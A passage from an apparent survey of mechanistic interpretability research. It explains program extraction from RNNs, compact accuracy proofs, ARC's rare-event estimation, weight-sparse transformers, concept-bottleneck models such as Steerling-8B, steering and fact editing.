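MIPS then simplifies the weights. Many sets of weights compute the same function. For example, doubling a number in the hidden state and halving every weight applied to it leaves the output unchanged. MIPS therefore converts weights to zeros and whole numbers where it can. One network had learned to add up the last five numbers in a list. Without the simplification, the extracted program had five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483, and it combined them in a way few readers would recognize as a sum. With the simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them. Both programs compute the same function, so even a correct program may explain very little.

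Next, MIPS decodes the hidden states into integers or bits. Suppose a hidden state is a single number with the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS rewrites the values as $1.5k + 0.2$, with $k$ equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. The network stores the integer $k$. In other networks the states form two, four or eight clusters, which MIPS encodes as one, two or three bits. The functions $f$ and $g$ then become lookup tables, and MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces each table.

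A network trained to add binary numbers had four clusters, which stood for an output bit and a carry. If $c$ and $d$ are the digits in the current column and $b$ is the carry from the previous one, the extracted program computes

$$\text{output} = (b + c + d) \bmod 2, \qquad \text{new carry} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } b+c+d > 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is ordinary column addition. Researchers found no good evidence of a carry in language models, but this small network clearly had one. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof doesn't cover the network, which could still fail on an input that nobody tried.

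MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 when shown example inputs and outputs and given three attempts. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved 19. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest. Unlike them, MIPS uses no human-written code as training data. The benchmark left out every task that the recurrent networks had failed to learn perfectly, so the 32 successes measure only how often MIPS could extract an algorithm that a network had already learned.

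Some failures were near misses, where noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries into the lookup table, so no simple formula fitted it. In tasks such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the networks stored information in continuous values rather than discrete ones. MIPS also failed on balanced parentheses and on addition modulo 4 to 8, though it succeeded on modulo 3.

The networks were tiny. For 16 of the tasks, a single number was enough for the hidden state, and the largest hidden state had 81 numbers. MIPS also tries every possible assignment of clusters to strings of bits, which quickly becomes impractical. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. Michaud and colleagues leave transformers to future work. Sawant and Krejčí describe the translation of network representations into executable rules as an emerging area of neurosymbolic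 AI, which combines neural networks with formal logic.

### Proving how accurate a network is

A proof can also apply to the network itself. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head, no MLP layers and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

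The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Attention rises by a factor of about 3.44 each time the number increases by 1, so if the two largest numbers are 60 and 58, the 60 gets $3.44^2$, or about 12, times as much attention as the 58. Copying is unreliable for numbers below 7, but only about one sequence in 7,000 contains only those numbers.

Gross and colleagues wanted to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some number $b$, using as little computation as possible. There are only $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so they could run the network on all of them. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works. But each additional number in the sequence would make the proof more than 64 times as long.

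A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Suppose the largest number is 60. If the network answers correctly when 5 is the only distracting number, and also when 12 is, then it answers correctly when both are present. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the network gives its answer) and one other. Still shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. They assume the worst about all the numbers well below the largest instead of checking each one separately.

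| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Assume the worst about small numbers | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The guarantees weaken because each shortcut replaces a calculation with a worst-case assumption. Researchers have to assume that the unexplained parts of a network take the most damaging values possible, rather than ablating those parts.

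The last two rows of the table show how understanding can improve a guarantee without making the proof longer. Suppose an output is the sum of $f = y$ and $g$, which is $-y$ plus something negligible, where $y$ is either 0 or 10. The sum is always close to 0. But the worst case for $f$ is 0, at $y = 0$, and the worst case for $g$ is about −10, at $y = 10$. Adding the two gives about −10, which no input can produce. Someone who knows that $g$ depends almost entirely on $y$ can cancel that part of it against $f$ before looking for the worst case. In the real proofs, this doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

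Gross and colleagues also compared proofs of the same length across the 151 networks. The more closely a network's attention followed the simple pattern in their explanation, the better the guarantee tended to be. In the clearest case, this closeness explained 41% of the variation in the guarantee between networks.

### How small errors add up

No explanation covers everything in a network, and the small parts left unexplained are a serious problem for proofs. Suppose that 10,000 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.001 from the score of the right answer. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically change the score by about 0.1 in total. If they all have the same sign, they change it by 10. With random signs, a network whose right answer leads by 1 would almost never make a mistake, but a proof could not rule one out without information about the signs.

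There was a similar problem in the proofs. The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices, and a single simple pattern approximates the product well. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice.

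This makes it hard to extend the method to deeper networks. The transformers in the study had a single layer, and even there Gross and colleagues could not find a way to verify the copying step with much less computation. They also knew exactly which inputs were possible and how likely each was, which is not true of the text people type into a language model.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nevertheless recommends compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. A stronger guarantee indicates a more accurate explanation, and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one. These measures could help researchers choose between explanations that pass the same intervention tests. But small errors can accumulate and weaken the guarantee even when the explanation is good.

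### Estimating behaviour from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates that hold in typical cases instead of guarantees that hold in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the proofs, is developing such estimates. It wants to predict how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if this is so rare that testers would never see it.

ARC's essay *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose that an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

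$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

About three million samples are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities, whereas observing a catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$. The answer depends on the conditions being independent. If some part of the model made them occur together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million.

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Unlike the standard most interpretability researchers use, this one does not require people to understand the explanation. ARC expects that a full explanation of a network could be as long and as hard to read as the network itself. An algorithm would use the explanation to calculate the estimate.

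*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was an early attempt that used small transformer language models. It compared two approaches. One searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects for the bias this search introduces. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolates to rare values. Both did better than plain random sampling, and the search for inputs did best. ARC then turned to a simpler problem that it could analyse mathematically.

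Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied MLPs with random weights, before any training. The task is to calculate the network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve. For one neuron this is easy. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and follow the standard bell curve, then $3x_1 + 4x_2$ also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. The average output of the neuron is

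$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + 4x_2)\big] = \frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1.99,$$

and nobody has to run the neuron on a single input to find it.

In later layers, the neurons' inputs are correlated and no longer follow an exact bell curve. Wu and colleagues therefore track the means, how pairs of neurons vary together, and higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve, and update them all from layer to layer. If they track cumulants up to order $K$ in a network with $n$ neurons per layer, the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$. For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, they prove their method needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and results from experiments with ReLU were consistent with it.

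In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method was often slower in running time because ARC had not optimized the code.

The method helps most with rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no examples of such an event.

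Depth remains a problem even for random networks. In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited others to improve on the method, first on networks with 32 layers and 2.1 million weights. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries in that round mostly used variations on sampling. For the next round, the organizers made the networks wider and shallower, with 16.8 million weights, to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

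### From random networks to trained ones

These estimates could eventually change end-to-end training. In ordinary training, a dangerous event that never appears in a batch of examples has no effect on the weights. Training on an estimate calculated from the weights could take such an event into account without any example of it, though the loss would still concern only the final output. Wu and colleagues tried this on a very small scale by training a network with 8 neurons per layer to imitate a random one with 16. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

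The method is reliable only for random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, while the algorithm tracks only the low-order ones. The algorithm would need extra information about which high-order cumulants to track. ARC hopes to collect this information during training, as each structure forms, because the finished weights might hide it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and a network's weights could in principle be scrambled the same way.

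So far, ARC reports partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer is trained. AIcrowd's *problem setup* refers contestants to AlgZoo, a collection of ARC models that nobody had yet interpreted, although each has fewer than 1,500 weights. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from 2026, an ARC researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case in which structure found in a network improves the estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

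## Training networks so that their mechanism can be read

Most of the methods described so far start from a network that was trained without regard to how hard it would be to read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that this is the wrong starting point for decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment. An explanation that is separate from a model cannot be completely faithful to it. If it were, it would compute the same thing, and we could use it instead of the model. If a simpler explanation is wrong for one patient in ten, a doctor cannot tell which patients those are. The objection also applies to circuits, which usually leave part of a behaviour unexplained.

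Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. A list of three rules predicts arrest within two years about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will offend again. The list predicts an arrest only for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. A judge can see that the list uses age and sex, and can object to that. Underspecification gives some reason to expect accurate interpretable models to exist, because if many different models fit the data equally well, a simple one may be among them.

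The rule list works because each of its inputs is meaningful by itself. A single pixel or token means little, and nobody knows how to write a short list of rules that continues a Python program. For tasks like this, researchers keep the neural network but constrain its training. They can limit the connections inside the network or route its predictions through concepts that people have named.

### Setting nearly all the weights to zero

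In an ordinary transformer, every MLP neuron takes input from every channel, or number, in the residual stream. With 2,048 channels, a neuron has 2,048 incoming weights, and a researcher has to consider all of them to learn what the neuron responds to. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI removed most of these connections by training small language models on Python code while keeping nearly all of the weights at zero.

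Each training step begins with the usual adjustment $\Delta W$ to a table of weights $W$. The training program then keeps only the $k$ largest entries, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero:

$$W \leftarrow \mathrm{Top}_k(W + \Delta W)$$

In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The network starts with all its weights, and the number kept, $k$, falls gradually over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough. The models also keep only about a quarter of their activations at each step, and they have a separate lookup table for common pairs of tokens so that the remaining weights don't have to store them.

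A neuron that reads from only a few channels cannot recover a concept spread over hundreds of them, so training tends to store each concept in a few places, which reduces superposition. At a fixed model size, greater sparsity makes circuits simpler but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes circuits simpler and predictions better.

### Cutting out a circuit

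Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. The circuit's nodes are single neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights between these nodes.

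Every node $i$ gets a switch, controlled by a number $\tau_i$. The node is on if $\tau_i$ is positive, and otherwise its activation stays fixed at its average over the training text. Gradient descent adjusts the switches, but not the weights, to minimize

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i H(\tau_i),$$

where $H$ is 1 for a node that is on and 0 for one that is off. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the method substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

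At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code about equally well. The circuits were also necessary, in the sense that ablating only their nodes badly damaged task performance.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. If the text so far is `print("hello`, two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is a quote detector, positive for both single and double marks. The other indicates the type of mark, and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

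A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query is a positive constant, so when the string should close, the head attends mainly to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive value raises the score of the double mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single one. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so it accounts for a fair share of what these parts do.

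Gao and colleagues also tested the claim about the query on ordinary code. Replacing the query with a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. The constant is a good approximation, but some of the query's variation evidently affects the model's predictions there.

### A failure that the circuit predicted

Another circuit determines whether the model ends a Python list with `]` or, if the list is nested, `]]`. The embedding of an opening bracket marks it in three residual channels. An attention head has queries that are almost zero, so it attends to all the tokens so far about equally and averages this mark over them. If the average is high enough, a second head makes the model write `]]`.

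The signal is proportional to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of opening brackets and $n$ is the number of tokens. A nested list with two opening brackets among 20 tokens gives 0.1, and a flat list of the same length with one gives 0.05, so a threshold between those values separates them. But if the nested list grows to 100 tokens, its signal drops to 0.02, below the short flat list's 0.05. Anyone who understands the circuit can predict that the model will close long nested lists with too few brackets, and that stray opening brackets in a comment above a flat list will make it write too many.

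Both predictions were correct. The complete model failed on long lists, not just the pruned circuit, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation of the sparse model, because the researchers predicted the failure from the circuit before looking for it. It is weaker evidence about the dense models, because other ways of counting brackets could also fail on long lists.

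The bracket circuit is much less isolated than the one for quotation marks. Its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simplified account omits other parts that have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues also had to remove some redundant parts by hand and rescale others to compensate. They interpreted only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place again.

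### Small circuits that the model does not use

In February 2026 a researcher replicated the method with models trained on short English stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, although on one of the three tasks only two of the sparse models did. The circuits also looked interpretable, but several tests showed that the pruning can find circuits that misrepresent the model.

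One task was to continue a sentence such as "when Leo ran home," with "he" or "she". The researcher replaced it with a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the nonsense task with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, but the nonsense circuit was still small enough to be mistaken for a real finding.

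Part of the reason is that the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size just before the output. Suppose the nodes in a circuit add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer to a stream of size 10. After rescaling, that is 1% of the total. If pruning shrinks the stream to 0.5, the same 0.1 becomes 20% and can decide the answer. When the researcher kept the original model's scaling during pruning, the circuits became much larger.

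Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". A circuit can find the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. Pruning used only sentences with one male and one female name, so both rules gave the same answer. The complete model was right 89% of the time on these sentences and 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it cannot have relied mainly on the second rule. The researcher pruned it 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits had isolated the second rule and gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

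Pruning could also change the meaning of individual nodes. One node detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original. In a pronoun circuit, a head that attended to the name in the original model attended equally to every word after pruning. The circuit still worked only because the remaining value channels were nearly inactive on words other than names.

These results are evidence against the pruning method rather than against sparse training. The experiments also used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than the original work's mean ablation. Mean ablation might be more faithful, but it gave circuits of around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. Their bracket circuit correctly predicted how the complete model would fail,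 which is stronger evidence for it than its small size. Random or adversarial masks, like those used in parameter decomposition, would be a harder test for the other circuits.

### What a single weight is for

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) tested sparse models without searching for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they asked whether a short description can state when a single weight matters. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on ordinary text and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a small Python function that returns true at some tokens and false at others.

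To score a description $f$, they switched the weight off everywhere except where $f$ is true:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

$L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight off everywhere, and $L_f$ the loss with it on only where $f$ is true. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and switching it back on only where $f$ is true leaves a rise of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. A second test switched the weight on only where $f$ is false, which should recover almost nothing. A weight counted as interpretable if recovery was at least 0.75 in the first test and at most 0.25 in the second. The description also had to be false for at least half of the tokens, which ruled out descriptions such as "everywhere".

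For one weight in a sparse model of Python code, the description was that the token is "import" or "from". This description recovered 100% of the effect, and the reverse test recovered none. The table shows the share of nonzero weights in the MLP layers that passed, first on the text the description was based on, then on new text, and finally in a stricter test that required a reliably high average over ten new samples.

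| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on short stories have the same architecture, so the difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret. Most of the nonzero weights still failed. Some may have a clear role that the descriptions could not express, since almost all the descriptions referred to one token or its neighbours and none referred to a condition such as "inside an open string". The rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

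Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also found detail that a description of a whole neuron would hide. One neuron responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights matter for different kinds of numbers, such as those with one, two or three digits. But they stress that their descriptions cover when a weight is active, not what it computes. A complete account of the neuron would also have to explain how the nine weights work together.

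### Bridges to a dense model

Sparse training doesn't make the dense models that people already use easier to interpret, so Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. They placed a bridge between the two models before each attention step and each MLP layer. One half of each bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half converts them back.

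Training optimizes the accuracy of translation in both directions. It also optimizes mixed runs, in which the computation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other, so that their output matches the dense model's normal output. If the outputs match wherever the crossing takes place, the sparse model must hold roughly the same information as the dense one at every stage.

In a test with a sparse and a dense model, each with four layers, the researchers found the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark. They gave both models a string that opened with a double mark, changed the channel to its value for a single mark, and sent the change across the bridge to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. Editing a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect on the dense model.

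Like a transcoder, a bridged model may reach the same activations as the dense model by different steps. The edits show that the two models store a feature in corresponding places, but not that the dense model computes the feature with the sparse model's circuit.

### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck leaves most of the network dense and constrains one layer near the end. Koh and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 for classifiers. The network first scores a set of concepts chosen by people, and then computes its answer from those scores:

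$$x \rightarrow c \rightarrow y$$

A network that grades arthritis from a knee X-ray could first score bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint, then add up the scores with fixed weights. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that score and see how the grade changes. To train such a network, developers need labels for the bone spurs and joint narrowing as well as for the grade. End-to-end training needs only the grades, which is one of its main attractions.

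A score can contain information that its label does not suggest, a problem known as concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The score would still predict the network's output correctly, but someone who read only the label would misunderstand why. Also, no list of concepts covers everything a language model needs to write a sentence, so later versions for text and images add a second channel for unnamed information.

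### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs applied this design to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Unlike most language models, it writes in blocks of 64 tokens, filling in masked positions one after another, starting with those it predicts most confidently.

No suitable list of concepts existed, so Madsen and colleagues built one. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with about 500 million words and phrases. The team grouped these tags into more than 33,000 concepts, covering both subject matter and style, and trained a smaller model to label the whole training text with them. In a study, volunteers saw the words typical of a concept and rated how well different names fitted. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names of similar but wrong concepts. The automatic names therefore make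 sense to people, at least for the sample in the study.

Each label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which word. If $k_t$ is the strength the model gives a concept at token $t$, training compares the label with

$$1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t),$$

the chance that the concept occurs at least once. Strengths of 0.5 at two tokens and 0 elsewhere give 0.75.

The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output. It writes the final residual stream $h$ as a sum of three parts:

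$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{named}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unnamed}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{remainder}}$$

$K_i$ is a learned direction for named concept $i$, and $U_j$ is a direction for one of about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model develops by itself. Since the output scores are weighted sums of the numbers in $h$, the score of any token splits into the same parts. If a concept has a strength of 0.8 and its direction gives the token "gene" a score of 2.5, the concept adds 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 to that token's score. In its final form, the model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time.

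### How much the named concepts explain

The three parts add up exactly to $h$ by definition, because the remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left after subtracting the other two. This would be true even if the concept directions were random. As with lists of interactions, exactness matters less than how much the readable part contains.

Madsen and colleagues measure this with a figure they call concept contribution. If $a$, $b$ and $r$ are the sizes, ignoring signs, of what the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder add to a token's score, it is the average of

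$$\frac{a + b}{a + b + r}.$$

Steerling-8B scores 0.876, rising to 0.893 after the company trained it to follow instructions. But the formula counts named and unnamed concepts together. The score is 0.875 if named concepts contribute 6, unnamed concepts 1 and the remainder 1, and it is the same if named concepts contribute 1 and unnamed concepts 6. A person could read most of the reasons for the output in the first case but hardly any in the second.

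The team penalized overlap between the named and unnamed parts during training, but the measured overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 on their scale when the model learned to follow instructions. This makes small contributions harder to interpret. If "medicine" adds nothing to a score, the model may not have used that concept, or the unnamed part may have carried the same information.

Removing the remainder would automatically make the concept contribution 1. When the team tried this with a smaller model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31, and they kept the remainder. Instead, they drop it at random during training, which pushes the model to rely on the concepts.

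Even if a prediction came entirely from named concepts, the explanation would start only at the concept module. The layers that compute the concepts' strengths are an ordinary dense transformer. If "medicine" raises the score of a word, the module does not show how the model classified the passage as being about medicine, or whether it used the right evidence. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and promise to explain particular contributions rather than every neuron and attention head.

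The concept directions have a precise meaning at the output, but a steering experiment shows that the earlier layers may not have learned to respond to them. The team took a version of the model from late in its main training, added a concept's direction to the residual stream in its transformer layers, and checked whether the model then wrote about that concept. For roughly a third of the concepts, adding the direction did not activate the concept in the module at any strength.

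On a scale from 0 to 2, training the model on such interventions raised the presence of the intended concept in the text from 1.07 to 1.25 and the quality of the writing from 0.97 to 1.06. The training made the directions more useful for controlling the model, but it did not explain the steps that normally produce a concept.

### What the constraints cost

Madsen and colleagues tested whether a concept module makes a language model worse by training smaller models with and without one, over three orders of magnitude of compute. They report a small, fixed shift in how performance improves with compute, rather than a growing penalty. Loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.060 for ordinary models and −0.070 for models with concepts. The list of concepts has a fixed size, so the module held about 89% of the weights in the smallest models, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B.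 That large share made the smallest models unusually poor and the later improvement look faster, so the difference in exponents doesn't mean that models with concepts will overtake ordinary ones.

Larger models also did better on the team's measures of interpretability, including concept contribution. The team used the small models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, which was reasonably close to the actual loss of 2.72. However, the direct comparisons between models with and without concepts stop well below 8 billion weights.

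The only comparison available at full size is with models from other companies and institutes. The figures are average percentage scores on two sets of standard tests.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
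| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B scores about 6 points below the average of the models it is compared with, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Afterwards the gap is about 12 points. The comparison models are also old, dating from 2023 to early 2025. The concept module may cause some of the gap, but other parts of the training may also have contributed. Steerling-8B saw little mathematics and code in its main training, and late in that training the team masked so much of the text that the model lost general knowledge. A later stage of training with less masking and better data raised its score on one test of knowledge by 17 points. There is no way to tell how much of the remaining gap the module causes without an 8-billion-weight model that had the same training but no concepts.

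Labelling the training text took little compute compared with training Steerling-8B itself. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight per token, so running a labelling model with 0.6 billion weights over 1.5 trillion tokens needs about $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Training Steerling-8B took $7.6 \times 10^{22}$, about 40 times as many.

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. AI chips are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. When the few nonzero weights are scattered, the chip must either multiply many zeros or fetch each weight separately. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks but only about 60 trillion on its more flexible circuits. Better software would narrow the gap, but the researchers do not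 expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

| | Weight-sparse transformer | Concept module |
|---|---|---|
| What people can read | Single connections, in circuits for simple tasks | The last step, as far as it uses named concepts |
| Largest scale so far | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 8 billion weights |
| Extra compute | 100 to 1,000 times, for equal ability | A few percent, plus labelling |
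| Loss of ability | Severe at equal compute | Small in matched small models, unmeasured at 8 billion weights |

The method that exposes the computation takes too much compute to use on a frontier model, and the less demanding method leaves most of the computation unread. Gao and colleagues suggest two ways around this limit. One is to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for the same circuits in larger dense models. The other is to bridge a sparse model to a frontier model only for a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests, so that the sparse model has much less to learn.

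## Correcting a network through its mechanism

In Gao and colleagues' bridge experiment, changing one readable channel in a sparse model changed how a dense model closed a string. Engineers can also correct an ordinary network directly, either by altering it after training or by controlling what it learns during training. Both methods use knowledge of the network's internals, though often much less than a full explanation.

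### Steering along a feature

The simplest correction changes the activations and leaves the weights alone. If $v$ is the direction of a feature, the engineer adds a multiple of it to the residual stream every time the network runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. If $v$ has length 1, the engineer can remove the feature completely by subtracting the amount present, $(h\cdot v)\,v$, from $h$.

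In the steering tests of *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the effect peaked at $\alpha = 10$, and larger values made the model's writing worse. Superposition is one likely reason. If a feature's direction $v$ overlaps slightly with another feature's direction, with a dot product of 0.1, then adding $10v$ also adds 1 to the measured strength of the other feature, which may be enough to activate it.

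Steering can work without anyone knowing how later layers use the direction, so its success is weak evidence of understanding. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of controlling two Gemma-2 models and found that plain instructions in the prompt worked better than every steering method tested, including sparse autoencoder features.

### Editing a stored fact

A more permanent correction changes the weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues tried to find where a language model stores a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They added noise to the tower's name so that the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored one activation at a time from a run without the noise. This form of activation patching is called causal tracing. Restoring activations in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the name,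 did the most to recover the correct answer.

Their editing method, ROME, treats one table of weights $W$ in such a layer as a store. Given a list of activations $k$ that identifies the tower, the table returns $Wk$, which carries facts about it. To make it return a new value $v_*$, which leads to "Rome", a simplified version of the edit is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k\cdot k}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any list perpendicular to $k$, the added term is zero and the output stays the same. The full method also protects lists that occur often.

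*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the tracing effect at each layer with the success of an edit there, for many facts. The tracing results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little. The success of the earlier edits therefore does not confirm that tracing had found the right place.

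The residual stream makes this less surprising. Suppose layer 15 adds 4 to the score of "Paris", and an edit at layer 5 makes later layers add 10 to the score of "Rome". The model now answers "Rome", although the original fact is still stored. A successful edit therefore shows that the edited layer can influence the answer, but not that it stored the fact.

Later work suggests that location matters more for how robust a correction is. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared editing parts chosen for their effect on the output with editing parts chosen for their role, the MLP layers that look up facts about a subject. Edits to only the lookup layers held up better when the researchers changed the format of the question or tried to retrain the network on the old fact. Hase and colleagues' result counts against using causal tracing to choose a layer, but it does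 not rule out editing based on a fuller account of the mechanism.

### Deciding in advance where a capability goes

Engineers don't have to search for where a network stores something if they choose the location during training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposed doing this by blocking part of the gradient. The network runs as usual on every example, but each kind of example can change only the weights assigned to it.

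In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 303 million weights. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 for every number in the residual stream except the first. After training, that number was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not blocked gradients for those tokens. They could steer the model towards writing about California by raising this number alone.

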